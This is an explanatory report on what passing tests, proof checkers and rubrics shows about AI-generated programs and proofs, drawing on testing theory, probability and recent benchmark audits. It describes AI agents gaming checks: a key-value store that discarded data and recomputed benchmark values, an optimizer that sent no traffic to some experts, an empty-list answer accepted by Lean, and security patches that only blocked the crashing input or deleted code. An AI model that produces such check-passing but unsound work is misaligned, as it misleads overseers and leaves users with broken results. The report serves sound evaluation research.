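# Does Passing Every Check Show That an AI Output Is Sound?

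## Checks, requirements and purposes

AI systems now write programs, mathematical proofs, reports and advice, often faster than anyone can read them. People accept much of this work because it passes a check, meaning a procedure fixed in advance that accepts, rejects or scores an output. For example, a company deploys a program because its tests ran without an error, and a mathematician trusts a long proof because a proof-checking program found no faulty step. Engineers have long asked what passing a check establishes, and the answer depends on how much of what people want from an output the check covers.

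### A database that threw its data away

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a system that uses several AI coding agents to write a key-value store from scratch for one particular job. A key-value store is a very simple database in which a program saves a value under a name, the key, and can later use that key to get the value back. The agents propose a design, write the code, run correctness tests and a speed benchmark, and revise the code based on the results. Liu and colleagues chose key-value stores partly because their correctness is so easy to judge. A read is correct if it returns exactly the bytes last written under that key.

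In one run the agents made no progress for about twelve rounds and then reported a sixfold jump in speed. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, opened the code and found a random-number generator in the code that handles reads. The benchmark, YCSB, generates its data, computing each value from the key and a small seed by a fixed formula. The new program discarded the values, kept 16 bytes per key, and used the formula to recompute each value when it was read. The recomputed values were correct, so the program passed the correctness tests, and it stored so little that the whole workload fitted into memory. Another program from the same project kept a single bit per key and showed a 37-fold gain.

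The system is useless as a database. A shop that saved a customer's address in it would get back whatever the benchmark's formula gives for that key instead of the address. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), many of them from the same Berkeley group, develop a general account of such failures in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, with this one as the central example.

### Kinds of check

Programmers' most common check is the *unit test*, which runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A *proof checker* is a program that confirms that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows by fixed rules. When a theorem is about a piece of software, its proof covers every input the theorem mentions, not just the ones somebody chose to test. Reports and advice can't be run, so people often score them with a *rubric*, a list of criteria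 that are usually weighted. A rubric for a medical answer might give a certain number of points for naming the warning signs and another number for giving the right dose. A *model judge* is a language model that reads an output and returns a verdict or a score, with or without a rubric.

One project can use several of these checks. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, had language models write code together with formal proofs that the code meets a specification, and ran three proof checkers on the results. They used a model judge to compare translated specifications with the originals. Some tasks also came with unit tests, which they hid from the models because a model that can see the tests can easily write code that passes them and does little else.

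The *output* is what the AI system produces for a task, such as a program, a proof, a report or an answer. The *stated requirements* are whatever somebody has written down about how the output must behave or what it must contain. The *purpose* is what the people responsible want the output for, whether or not they have written it down. Krentsel and colleagues add that a purpose has no official written form, because any sentence meant to capture it becomes another stated requirement, which may be wrong. An output is *sound* if it serves its purpose in the conditions in which people will use it. (Logicians use "sound" differently, for an argument that is valid and has true premises.) A check makes a *false acceptance* when it passes an unsound output, and a *false rejection* when it fails a sound one.

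### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished two kinds of checking, verification and validation. The usual wording goes back to computer scientist Barry Boehm's *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). As quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, an engineer asks "am I building the product right?" in verification and "am I building the right product?" in validation.

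NASA's systems engineering handbook distinguishes verification from validation. Verification proves that a product complies with every "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. For example, a pilot may be expected to read the controls in poor light. An engineer could verify a brightness requirement with a light meter. To validate the controls, according to the handbook, a pilot carries out flight tasks in a mock-up cockpit in that light. The pilot may still have trouble reading the controls even if their brightness meets the requirement. The handbook also discusses products that pass verification and then fail validation, which can lead to redesign, a compromise with the customer, or the end of the project.

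In a presentation to a systems engineering symposium, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) distinguish validating the requirements, which means asking whether they properly represent what the customer needs, from validating the product, which means having representative operators run it in a representative environment. The distinction is useful because the two failures need different fixes. Better test conditions won't help if the requirements are wrong, and the requirements may need no change even if the product was tested in the wrong conditions.

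An AI output that has passed its checks has at best been verified, but the claim that it is sound is the kind that engineers test through validation.

### From "passed" to "sound"

Someone who accepts an output because it passed is relying, usually without spelling it out, on an argument like this:

1. The output passed the check.
2. Whatever passes the check meets the stated requirements under the conditions assumed in checking.
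3. Whatever meets the stated requirements serves the purpose.
4. The real conditions match the assumed ones.

Therefore the output is sound.

The argument is valid, so anyone who grants all four premises has to grant the conclusion. Krentsel and colleagues use a formula that shows how much of the argument lies outside the check. They write the acceptance of a program as E(P, R, M) = pass, where P is the program, R the stated requirements, M the assumed conditions and E the evaluator, or check. The formula does not include the purpose or the real world, which affect the verdict only to the extent that R and M represent them faithfully.

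Premise 1 is seldom in doubt. Each of the others can be false, and each failure has a name.

**Evaluation gap.** Premise 2 is false when the check accepts an output that breaks the stated requirements even under the assumed conditions, usually because the tests don't try every case. Jitskit nearly produced an example. Liu and colleagues' sample specification forbids "torn reads", which return a mixture of old and new bytes because the value is being overwritten during the read. One version of the store produced torn reads 3 times in 675 million. Ten passes of code review missed the fault, and only a very large test run exposed it. If such failures occur at random, a suite that makes a million reads has less than half a percent chance of seeing even one, so it would almost always accept the faulty program. When the requirements and conditions are fixed, a proof can in principle close an evaluation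 gap, as can testing every possible input if there are few of them.

**Requirement gap.** Premise 3 is false when the stated requirements differ from the purpose. Krentsel and colleagues cite an optimizer whose task was to balance the load among a language model's "experts", the specialized subnetworks that divide its work. The optimizer improved its score by sending no traffic to some of them. The objective had omitted the requirement that every expert be used. This could have happened even under fully realistic test conditions.

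**Environment gap.** Premise 4 is false when the conditions assumed in checking differ from those of real use. (Krentsel and colleagues call this the "model gap", meaning a model of the surroundings. This report uses "environment gap" to avoid confusion with AI models.) Jitskit gives another example. A key-value store normally uses a hash function, a calculation that spreads arbitrary keys over the available storage slots. For a recorded trace of traffic from one of Meta's caches, the agents dropped the hash function and took the slot number straight from the key, which made the store 17% faster. The keys in the trace were whole numbers packed closely together, so no two of them landed in the same slot. Text keys or widely scattered numbers would collide, and the store would silently return wrong answers. Liu and colleagues point out that if the store's future users will have closely packed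 whole numbers as keys, the shortcut is a legitimate specialization, and the right response is to write the assumption into the specification.

### What was missing in the database case

Krentsel and colleagues find both a requirement gap and an environment gap in the store that recomputed its values. Nobody had specified that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply, and the benchmark's values were predictable, though real clients' values need not be. There was no significant evaluation gap, since the program did return the right bytes for the benchmark's values. A machine-checked proof of this would have succeeded without improving the database.

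The requirement half of this diagnosis is open to dispute. The sample specification from Liu and colleagues already requires a read to return the last value written. A program that recomputes benchmark values violates that requirement as soon as a client uses it to store an address. Liu and colleagues list the trick under overfitting to the workload, not under their separate heading for programs that satisfy the literal specification but violate an unwritten requirement. On this reading, the environment gap explains the whole false acceptance.

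But even on that reading, repairing the benchmark would leave the requirements as incomplete as before. If the researchers only replaced the predictable values with random ones, the recomputing program would fail at once, but the agents would keep searching against the same specification, which allows other ways of not keeping data. The sample specification has one rule about crashes, that a later write from a thread must never be present without the earlier one. Taken by itself, that rule allows a store that is completely empty after every crash.

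Suppose the researchers instead add the sentence that the store must preserve arbitrary client values, but keep the old benchmark. The benchmark never supplies such values, so the recomputing program still passes. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend hidden randomness in the test values, along with other kinds of tests, such as restarting the store or limiting its memory, that will expose a program that has stored nothing.

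### When a premise fails, and when none does

An argument with a false premise doesn't support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Similarly, a program may be good even if the test suite used to check it would pass many faulty ones. A faulty output that is accepted may also do no harm for years, because the conditions that would expose the fault never arise.

A problem in use doesn't prove that the check was wrong when it was run. Krentsel and colleagues imagine a program for graphics processors that passes its tests and runs correctly until a driver update leaves it with less memory and it crashes. The assumed conditions matched the real ones when the program passed, but not after the update. Premise 4, unlike premise 2, can therefore be true at the time of the check and become false later.

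All four premises can also be true together. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that takes two numbers from 0 to 255, adds them, and returns the remainder after division by 256. If the circuit only has to do this, one sentence states the requirement exactly, and there are only 65,536 pairs of inputs to test. Passing on all of them shows that the design is sound, but only for that one property. Someone who also cares how much power the circuit draws, or how it behaves when hot, needs further requirements and assumptions about the surroundings, any of which may be wrong.

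Most of what people ask AI systems for is less clearly defined than an adder, and much of it isn't software. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) observes that companies now use AI to turn policies into instructions for agents, and medical guidelines into recommendations for clinicians. An agent can follow all the resulting rules even though the person or model that wrote them left out an exception in the policy. This omission is a requirement gap, even though no program tests are involved.

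### A sorting function

A simple example makes the gaps easier to tell apart. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and checks only that the numbers in the result are in ascending order. A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list will pass, no matter how many lists it is tested on, because an empty list has no two numbers out of order.

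What is missing is the requirement that the result be a rearrangement of the input, or in mathematical language a permutation of it: the same numbers, each occurring as many times as before. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) contains the full requirement in a form that the proof checker Rocq can use. Lightly rewritten, it says that a function f is a sorting algorithm if

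for every list l, permutation(f(l), l) and IsSorted(f(l)).

The empty-list function satisfies IsSorted for every l. It satisfies the permutation condition only when l is empty to begin with.

A description of sorting can easily require more than "ascending order" and still be incomplete. For the input 3, 1, 2, 1, the correct output is 1, 1, 2, 3.

| Required in addition to ascending order | A wrong result that still passes |
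|---|---|
| Nothing | The empty list |
| The result is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in the input occurs in the result, and the reverse | 1, 2, 3 |
| Every number occurs equally often in both | None |

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) describes this difference in terms of full and partial post-conditions. A post-condition states what must be true of a program's result. A *full* post-condition accepts every correct result and rejects every wrong one, while a *partial* one accepts every correct result and some wrong ones. The paper's example is a function that should find the largest number in a list. The condition "the returned number is in the list" is partial because a function that returns the smallest number also satisfies it. Ascending order is likewise a partial post-condition for sorting.

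Even the full condition specifies only which list the function must return and sets no limit on how long it takes. A function that tries every ordering of the input until it finds a sorted one meets the condition, even though twenty different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orderings.

The kind of gap in the sorting example depends on what the written requirement includes and what the tests check. If the requirement is only "ascending order", the check enforces it perfectly, but the requirement falls short of the purpose, and the fix is to add the permutation condition. If the requirement already includes the permutation condition but the programmer left it out of the tests, the empty-list function passes despite breaking a stated requirement. This is an evaluation gap, and the fix is a better test. An example of an environment gap needs a different faulty function, one that sorts correctly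 but drops repeated numbers. If the tester assumes that real lists have no repeats, and so enforces the complete requirement only on lists without them, this function passes every test but loses entries from the first real list with a repeat.

Something very close to the empty-list function has turned up in practice. One of the tasks that Bursuc and colleagues collected called for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. The specification required the result to be in ascending order and to contain a number exactly when that number is in the input *and* occurs once in the result. Whoever wrote this presumably meant that every input number should appear exactly once. But the empty list also meets the condition, because no number is in it and none occurs once in it. Both sides of "exactly when" are therefore false for every number, so they agree. A language model returned the empty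 list with a short proof, and the proof checker Lean accepted it, correctly by its own rules.

When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of accepted solutions by hand, they judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak, so the sorting task was not an isolated case. The file for that task also included a worked example in which the right answer is the list 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123. The empty list fails this test, but Lean ignores the example because it is written as a comment.

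## What a pass proves and how strongly it counts as evidence

Since at least the 1970s, computer scientists have studied premise 2, that whatever passes the check meets the stated requirements. They first asked when a set of tests could prove a program correct, and found that tests seldom can unless the tester already knows a lot about the program. Passing may still be evidence that a program is correct even when it isn't proof, and fairly simple probability theory shows how strong that evidence is.

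### Wrong programs that pass every test

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a function that squares a whole number, and tests the result on 0, 1, 2 and 3. The function

f(x) = x² + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

passes all four tests whatever c is, because the added product is zero at each tested number. At 4 it returns 16 + 24c. Every whole number c other than zero gives a different wrong function, so infinitely many wrong functions pass. Testing 4 as well would catch these, but another infinite family, with the extra factor (x − 4), would pass all five tests. A cruder program could store the tested inputs in a table with their expected answers and return zero for everything else.

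The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, interprets this as an asymmetry in which one failed test shows that a program is incorrect, while a successful test shows much less. According to the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Dijkstra's 1972 text also discusses exceptions, namely functions with a finite set of inputs that a tester can try one by one. An 8-bit adder is one such function, but most programs accept far too many inputs to test them all.

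### When tests would amount to a proof

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, tried to say exactly what a good set of tests would need. They looked at the rule by which a tester chooses tests, which they called a criterion. "Run every statement in the program at least once" is a criterion, and many different test sets satisfy it. They defined two properties:

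- A criterion is *reliable* if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict, so that the program passes either all of them or none.
- A criterion is *valid* if, whenever the program has an error, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion reveals an error.

Their theorem is that if a criterion is reliable and valid, a program that passes a single test set satisfying the criterion is correct on every input. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the program passes such a test set but has an error somewhere. By validity, the program fails some test set that satisfies the criterion. By reliability, it then fails all of them, including the one it passed.

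An output can pass every check it is given without being sound. For example, a program that should double a number but squares it instead gives the right answer for 0 and 2 and the wrong one for every other whole number.

| Criterion | Reliable? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Test one number, either 0 or 2 | Yes, the program always passes | No |
| Test one whole number from 0 to 4 | No, the verdict depends on the choice | Yes |
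| Test one whole number above 2 | Yes, the program always fails | Yes |

Only the third criterion gives a trustworthy result, and a tester would have to know about the error to recognize that. Measuring coverage doesn't help here, because the program needs only one statement, so a single test with the number 2 runs all of it and passes. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that testing every statement, or even every path through a program, isn't usually enough.

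In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May credit Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand with the observation that, under these definitions, every criterion is reliable, valid or both for any given program. If a criterion isn't valid, the program has an error that no test set satisfying the criterion reveals. All those test sets therefore pass, which makes the criterion reliable. Having at least one of the two properties therefore doesn't distinguish a good criterion from a bad one. Both properties also depend on the particular program, so a criterion that has both may lose one when a programmer fixes an error.

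William Howden showed in 1976 that no procedure can produce, for every program and specification, a finite set of tests whose success guarantees correctness. One proof uses an arbitrary program M and a second program that, given a number n, runs M for n steps and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. Suppose the specification requires the second program to always return 0, which it does only if M never stops. If a procedure could supply a sufficient set of tests, running them would show whether M ever stops, but Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

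Every program has a sufficient finite test set. If the program is faulty, any finite set containing an input on which it fails is sufficient, and if it is correct, any finite set is. But it is hard to recognize such a set without already knowing whether the program is correct.

Tests can prove more when the tester already knows something about the program. In the squaring example, suppose the tester knows that the function is a polynomial of degree at most 4, meaning that it contains no power of x higher than the fourth. If the function differs from x², the difference is also a polynomial of degree at most 4, so the two can agree at no more than four points. Passing tests on five different numbers therefore proves that the function is correct for every input. A single test on a number picked at random from a million would miss an error at most four times in a million. Lipton (2022), in *Discussion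 about proving again*, recalls work from the late 1970s that used this idea to verify certain programs with random tests and a very small chance of error.

Other kinds of prior knowledge work too. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that finitely many tests suffice if both the program and a correct version of it belong to a known finite set of programs. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* makes progress by considering only a program's control structure, and only when a finite-state machine can represent it.

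In practice, testers usually divide the inputs into groups and assume that if the program handles one member of a group correctly, it handles them all. Bougé calls this a uniformity hypothesis. For a calendar program, a tester might try one date in each month and miss a fault that appears only on 29 February. Bougé concludes that a proof by testing requires both showing that the criterion is good enough and running the tests. A log of passed tests records only the second. Someone who shows that the criterion is good enough by reading the code and reasoning about it is no longer relying on the tests alone.

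### When nobody knows the right answer

All of this assumes that somebody can tell whether the program's result on a test is right. Software researchers call whatever makes this judgement the *oracle*, which may be a list of expected answers, a second program or a person. In 1982 Weyuker pointed out that some programs have no practical oracle, often because people wrote them to find an answer they didn't have. An engineer who simulates the heat flow in a new engine can reject an impossible temperature or compare the result with another simulation, but a plausible wrong answer may survive both checks. People who ask AI systems for forecasts or original research are in the same position.

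Even when an oracle exists, it may be poor. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, criticize an earlier theory of testing for requiring only that the oracle pass every correct program, since an oracle that accepts everything meets that condition. They define a second property, that whenever the oracle accepts a test run, the program behaved correctly in that run. They judge correctness by what the software actually has to do, which the written requirements may misstate. They say oracles rarely have this property in practice, because an oracle may observe only some of a program's outputs or stored data and miss faults in the rest. So a tester who concludes from a pass that the program is right on the tested inputs is often claiming more than the pass established.

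### The failure rate after a run of passes

Most people who accept a program don't need proof that it never fails, and would be content to know that it fails rarely. Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random from real use and the program handles all of them correctly. Let r be the program's failure rate, the share of real uses on which it goes wrong. The chance that all n tests pass is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

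The tester can now work out how large r could be before such a run of luck becomes implausible. Setting the expression equal to 5% and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 1% after 300 passes with no failures and about 0.1% after 3,000.

The 95% means that if the failure rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 tests would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%. Ruling out rarer faults takes many more tests. Jitskit's torn reads occurred about once in 225 million reads, so by the same rule a tester would need about 675 million clean reads to bound the rate at that level.

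The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The tests are a random sample of real use. Zhu and colleagues distinguish this "representative" kind of random testing from sampling in which, for example, every possible input is equally likely. Only the representative kind bounds the failure rate that users will meet.
- The tests are independent of each other, and the failure rate stays the same from the tests to the period of use.
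- The oracle notices every failure.
- The program is the same one throughout. If a programmer repairs it after a failure, the earlier passes belong to a different program.
- Nobody wrote or chose the program by looking at these particular tests. A program that stores the 300 expected answers in a table passes all 300 tests and may fail on everything else.

The bound also gives every failure equal weight. A program that fails in 0.5% of uses might make small rounding errors, or it might fail exactly when a patient's record contains an allergy.

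### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Aircraft control software has to fail far less often than once in a hundred uses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission can be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, the system would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies side by side would take 114 years. A good estimate needs more than one failure, so the testing would have to run even longer. The 3/n rule gives a similar answer. At ten inputs a second, the required failure rate is about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs, which would take roughly 10¹⁵ tests without a failure to show, or more than three million years at normal speed.

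Butler and Finelli also examine a possible shortcut, fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment they cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is about 1.3 years. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to it.

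Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in 1993 with a different argument. Suppose an observer starts by treating every possible failure rate for a program as equally likely, then watches it run for t hours without a failure. The observer should then give the program about even odds of running for another t hours without one. A year without a failure therefore supports modest confidence about the next year and very little about the next thousand years.

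These results don't count against testing ordinary software, where a failure rate of 0.1% may be acceptable and a few thousand well-chosen tests can support the claim that the rate is that low. But a program with that failure rate would fail about a thousand times a day if it ran a million times a day.

### The chance that a passing output is sound

The 3/n rule is about how often one program fails. Someone who receives many outputs from an AI system and keeps the ones that pass wants to know instead what share of the accepted outputs are sound. That share depends on both the check and the quality of the outputs before the check.

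Let p be the share of outputs that are sound before any checking, and let f be the chance that an unsound output passes. Assume for now that sound outputs always pass. Of all the outputs, a share p are sound and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are unsound and pass anyway. The probability that a passing output is sound is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the chance that an accepted output is sound. If a check passes every sound output and a fraction f = 5% of unsound ones, and the system is right half the time, about 95% of accepted outputs are sound. On a much harder task, where only 1% of outputs are sound, the same check brings that share to only about 17%. Out of 10,000 outputs, all 100 sound ones pass, but so do 495 of the 9,900 unsound ones, so only 100 of the 595 accepted outputs are sound.

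| Share sound before the check | f = 100% | f = 50% | f = 5% | f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 69% | 96% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 17% | 67% |

A pass multiplies the odds that an output is sound by 1/f, so a check with f = 5% multiplies them by 20, whether they start at one to one or at one to 99. For the harder task, which starts at one to 99, a pass still leaves the odds at about one to five.

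Real checks also reject some sound outputs. Staats and colleagues give the example of an oracle that rejects 1.3334 because the expected value is one and a third, even though the application needs no greater accuracy. If only half of the sound outputs pass, a pass multiplies the odds that an output is sound by 10 instead of 20.

The formula needs values for p and f, and people often have neither. Researchers have measured f for some widely used test suites and found it higher than users had assumed. The value of f also depends on what sort of unsound outputs reach the check, and it rises when a system generates or selects outputs specifically to pass.

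### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on the quantity this report calls f. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo (2018) calls a claim *severely tested* to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found flaws if there were any. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, Mayo (2025) calls that probability the severity with which the claim has passed. For a check on an AI output, it is roughly 1 − f. If the check would have passed the output whether or not it was sound, the severity is zero and the pass isn't evidence, a case Mayo labels "bad evidence, no test".

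Mayo deliberately leaves p out of severity. She distinguishes how well tested a claim is from how probable it is, and holds that a claim can be probable and yet "terribly tested". If an AI system gets 99% of simple conversions between miles and kilometres right, a conversion that nobody has tested is very probably sound. By contrast, an output for the harder task in the last section has passed a fairly severe test (f = 5%) but is still probably unsound.

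This is a real disagreement about evidence, and Bayesians would say the second case shows why ignoring p is a mistake. Someone deciding whether to use an output does need p, or at least a rough idea of it, because the decision depends on how likely the output is to be sound. But severity better measures what the check contributed. A company could report that 99% of its accepted outputs are sound even if its check accepts everything, because the AI system already produces sound outputs 99% of the time. If the company later gave the system harder tasks, the check would not catch any unsound outputs.

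### Evidence about one defect at a time

So far f has been a single number, but a check may catch some kinds of defect much more reliably than others. *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (Mayo, 2004) argues that a test that detects no error indicates that a particular error is absent if the test would very probably have detected that error had it been present. A pass can therefore be strong evidence that an output is free of one defect without being any evidence that it is free of others.

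For example, a check on a sorting function might test whether its output is in ascending order. If the function returns its input unchanged, its chance of passing, f, is tiny, because even one random list of ten numbers has less than one chance in three million of already being in order. If the function always returns an empty list, it always passes, so f is 1.

When f is 1, the formula gives p, the probability of soundness before the check. Even a few undetectable defects can limit what a check achieves overall. For example, a check might be run on 10,000 outputs, of which 5,000 are sound, 4,500 have ordinary faults and 500 have a defect it can't detect. It misses 1% of the ordinary faults.

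| | Accepted outputs | Share sound |
|---|---|---|
| The original check | 5,545 | 90.2% |
| A check that misses only 0.01% of ordinary faults | about 5,500 | 90.9% |
| The original check plus another that catches half of the hidden defects | 5,295 | 94.4% |

A second check that catches half of the hidden defects adds more than four percentage points, even if it catches nothing else, while making the first check a hundred times better at what it already does well adds less than one.

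The hidden defect also becomes more common, rising from 5% of all outputs to 9% of those that pass, because the check removes most of the other faulty outputs. Sound outputs are ten times as common as outputs with the hidden defect both before and after the check. A pass therefore doesn't help distinguish a sound output from one with this defect, even though it makes the output much more likely to be sound.

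The key-value store that recomputed its values had a defect of this kind, with f equal to 1 on the original benchmark and close to zero on one with long random values. After a billion correct reads on the original benchmark, the 3/n rule would have given a very low upper bound on the failure rate, but only for that benchmark's data.

People often try to lower f by combining checks. If two checks each pass 5% of unsound outputs, together they pass only 0.25%, provided that unsound outputs that pass the first are no more likely than others to pass the second. Butler and Finelli discuss the same condition in systems where several separately written programs vote on each answer. Engineers who claim very high reliability for such systems assume that the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could justify this assumption at the reliability required.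 Checks on AI outputs are often dependent for an obvious reason, such as using the same test data. Two test suites that both took their values from the benchmark's formula would each have passed the store that kept no data, so running both would have been no better than running one.

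## Test suites that accept wrong outputs and reject right ones

For programs, the check in premise 2 is usually a test suite. Over the last decade, researchers have re-examined programs that passed such suites, using more tests, formal specifications or manual review. Their results allow rough estimates of f, the chance that an unsound output passes, for test suites used in practice.

### Plausible patches

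The problem first became well known in automated program repair, where software searches for a *patch*, a code change that fixes a known bug. Early systems such as GenProg tried many variants of a program and kept one that passed the tests. Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes every available test, but Nafis (2026) notes in *Decided or Open?* that many plausible patches are incorrect.

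*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies on the subject. In one of the earliest, from 2015, Qi and colleagues reran archived patches and found that some passed the tests but broke the program's functions. In one setup, the tools were repairing the interpreter for the language PHP, and the patched interpreter was used to help check its own test results. In a later collection of 1,988 plausible (test-passing) patches from a single repair tool, reviewers had labelled only 83, about 4%, as correct. These tools changed code more or less blindly, so few of their candidates were sound to begin with, which partly explains the low share.

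Language models propose much better candidates, but the tests used to grade them had the same weakness. HumanEval, a standard benchmark from OpenAI, has 164 small programming tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each, according to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which has a language model suggest further inputs, automatically alters them to get many more, and compares each program's results with those of a trusted *reference solution*. EvalPlus produced about 80 times as many tests. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the share of tasks models solved then fell by 13.6 to 15.3% on average. Only the tests had changed, so the drop consists of programs that the original tests accepted and the new ones rejected.

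### Passing patches that break the requirements

SWE-bench is closer to professional work than HumanEval, whose tasks are single functions. In each SWE-bench task, an AI agent receives a real software project and an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. The agent changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. Both the tests and the reference solution come from the change the project's developers made.

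The developers wrote those tests to check their own patch and had no reason to anticipate every wrong one. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The task is to change escape(), a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. This also requires a change to urlize(), which turns web addresses into links. The tests check only the output of escape(), so a patch passes even if it leaves urlize() unchanged. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes such coverage gaps, where the tests never run the affected code, from "semantic blind spots", where they run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right.

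Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how often patches pass their tests but are still wrong in *SWE-PROOF*. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset of SWE-bench, and its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. A second language model then audited each accepted patch, using the issue, the hidden tests, the patched code and a formal specification of the right behaviour to look for an input on which the patch went wrong. A program reran each proposed counterexample and counted it only if the patch failed and the reference solution passed. If the search was inconclusive, the patch still counted as correct. After the audit, 58.2% of the 500 tasks still counted as solved.

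The agent passed every test on 425 of 500 tasks, and 291 of those patches survived the audit. The audit therefore overturned 134 of 425 accepted patches, or 31.5%. Ma and colleagues describe the difference as 26.8% of the patches that passed every test, but it is 26.8 percentage points, calculated from shares of all 500 tasks. One appendix contradicts the main text by stating that nobody has run this audit on the unaided agent. The same appendix reports a related setting, in which the agent also wrote out requirements in structured English. The audit found violations in 122 of 421 accepted patches there, or 29.0%, so the share is about three in ten by either figure.

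Ma and colleagues also tested whether stating the requirements better would help, and whether they had to be stated formally. They gave the agent a correct specification written either in a formal language or in EARS, a set of fixed sentence patterns for plain-English requirements.

| Specification given to the agent | Passed the hidden tests | Also passed the stricter grading |
|---|---|---|
| Formal (average of three languages) | 95.1% | 94.2% |
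| Structured plain English | 97.8% | 80.0% |

They conclude that only a formal specification closes the gap between passing the tests and being correct. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to, because the stricter grading differed between the rows. With a formal specification, the agent also wrote a version of its fix in the verifier's language, a verifier confirmed that this version met the specification, and three model judges compared it with the submitted patch. With plain English, the auditor searched for counterexamples. They don't report running that search on the patches in the first row. Across the experiments, the judges accepted 99.5% of what they saw, which could mean that the two versions agreed or that the judges were too lenient.

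The contrast was even larger when the agent wrote the specification itself. Stricter grading lowered the score by 0.1 points with formal specifications and by 27.0 with plain English ones. But here the verifier compared the agent's work with the agent's own specification. When a stronger model later audited 2,000 of the formal specifications, it rejected 63.6% of them, mostly because they covered only part of what the issue required. Writing them also didn't help the agent pass the hidden tests. Compared with the unaided agent, it scored 0.6 points higher with the best of the three formal languages and 1.2 points lower with the worst.

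### Patches that only stop the crash

A security patch can pass the usual check without fixing the flaw, because the check is so simple. It reruns an input that crashed the program, and the patch passes if the crash no longer happens. An agent can therefore pass by blocking only that input.

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, in which autonomous systems had to find and fix flaws in real open-source software. The final had 63 flaws, most of them written for the competition. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, gave the same flaws to two simpler agents as a baseline, Claude Code (a general coding agent) and MultiRetrieval (a minimal patching agent). A patch had to compile, stop the crash and pass the project's functional tests. Two security experts then reviewed the patches that passed all three checks, and judged 20 of 53 from Claude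 Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval (46%) to be semantically wrong. The denominators appear to count flaws rather than individual patches, since the remaining 33 and 31 equal the numbers of flaws that the two agents fixed.

The experts found several kinds of error. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, agents often capped the number of iterations without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Another patch stopped archives from writing files outside their folder by rewriting relative links as absolute ones, which changes what the user gets. A third removed a call that frees memory, which introduced a leak.

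These agents used models from 2025. The more accurate finalists in the competition did better, with 16 to 21% of their patches wrong. Zhang and colleagues observe that these finalists tested patches against several crashing inputs, generated new inputs after patching, or had a model review the patch.

With newer models the crash test has become almost useless for telling agents apart. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They added four checks to the original crash test:

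- The patched program must survive other inputs that trigger the same flaw.
- It must not crash on ordinary inputs.
- Its output on ordinary inputs must match that of a reference solution.
- It must pass the project's unit tests.

On average, 83.1% of the patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% passed every check. For OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 97.2% and 59.2%. One agent stopped a crash in a network analysis library by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information from encrypted connections. The crash test also misranked the agents. An agent that stopped 96.2% of the crashes solved fewer tasks than one that stopped 77.9%.

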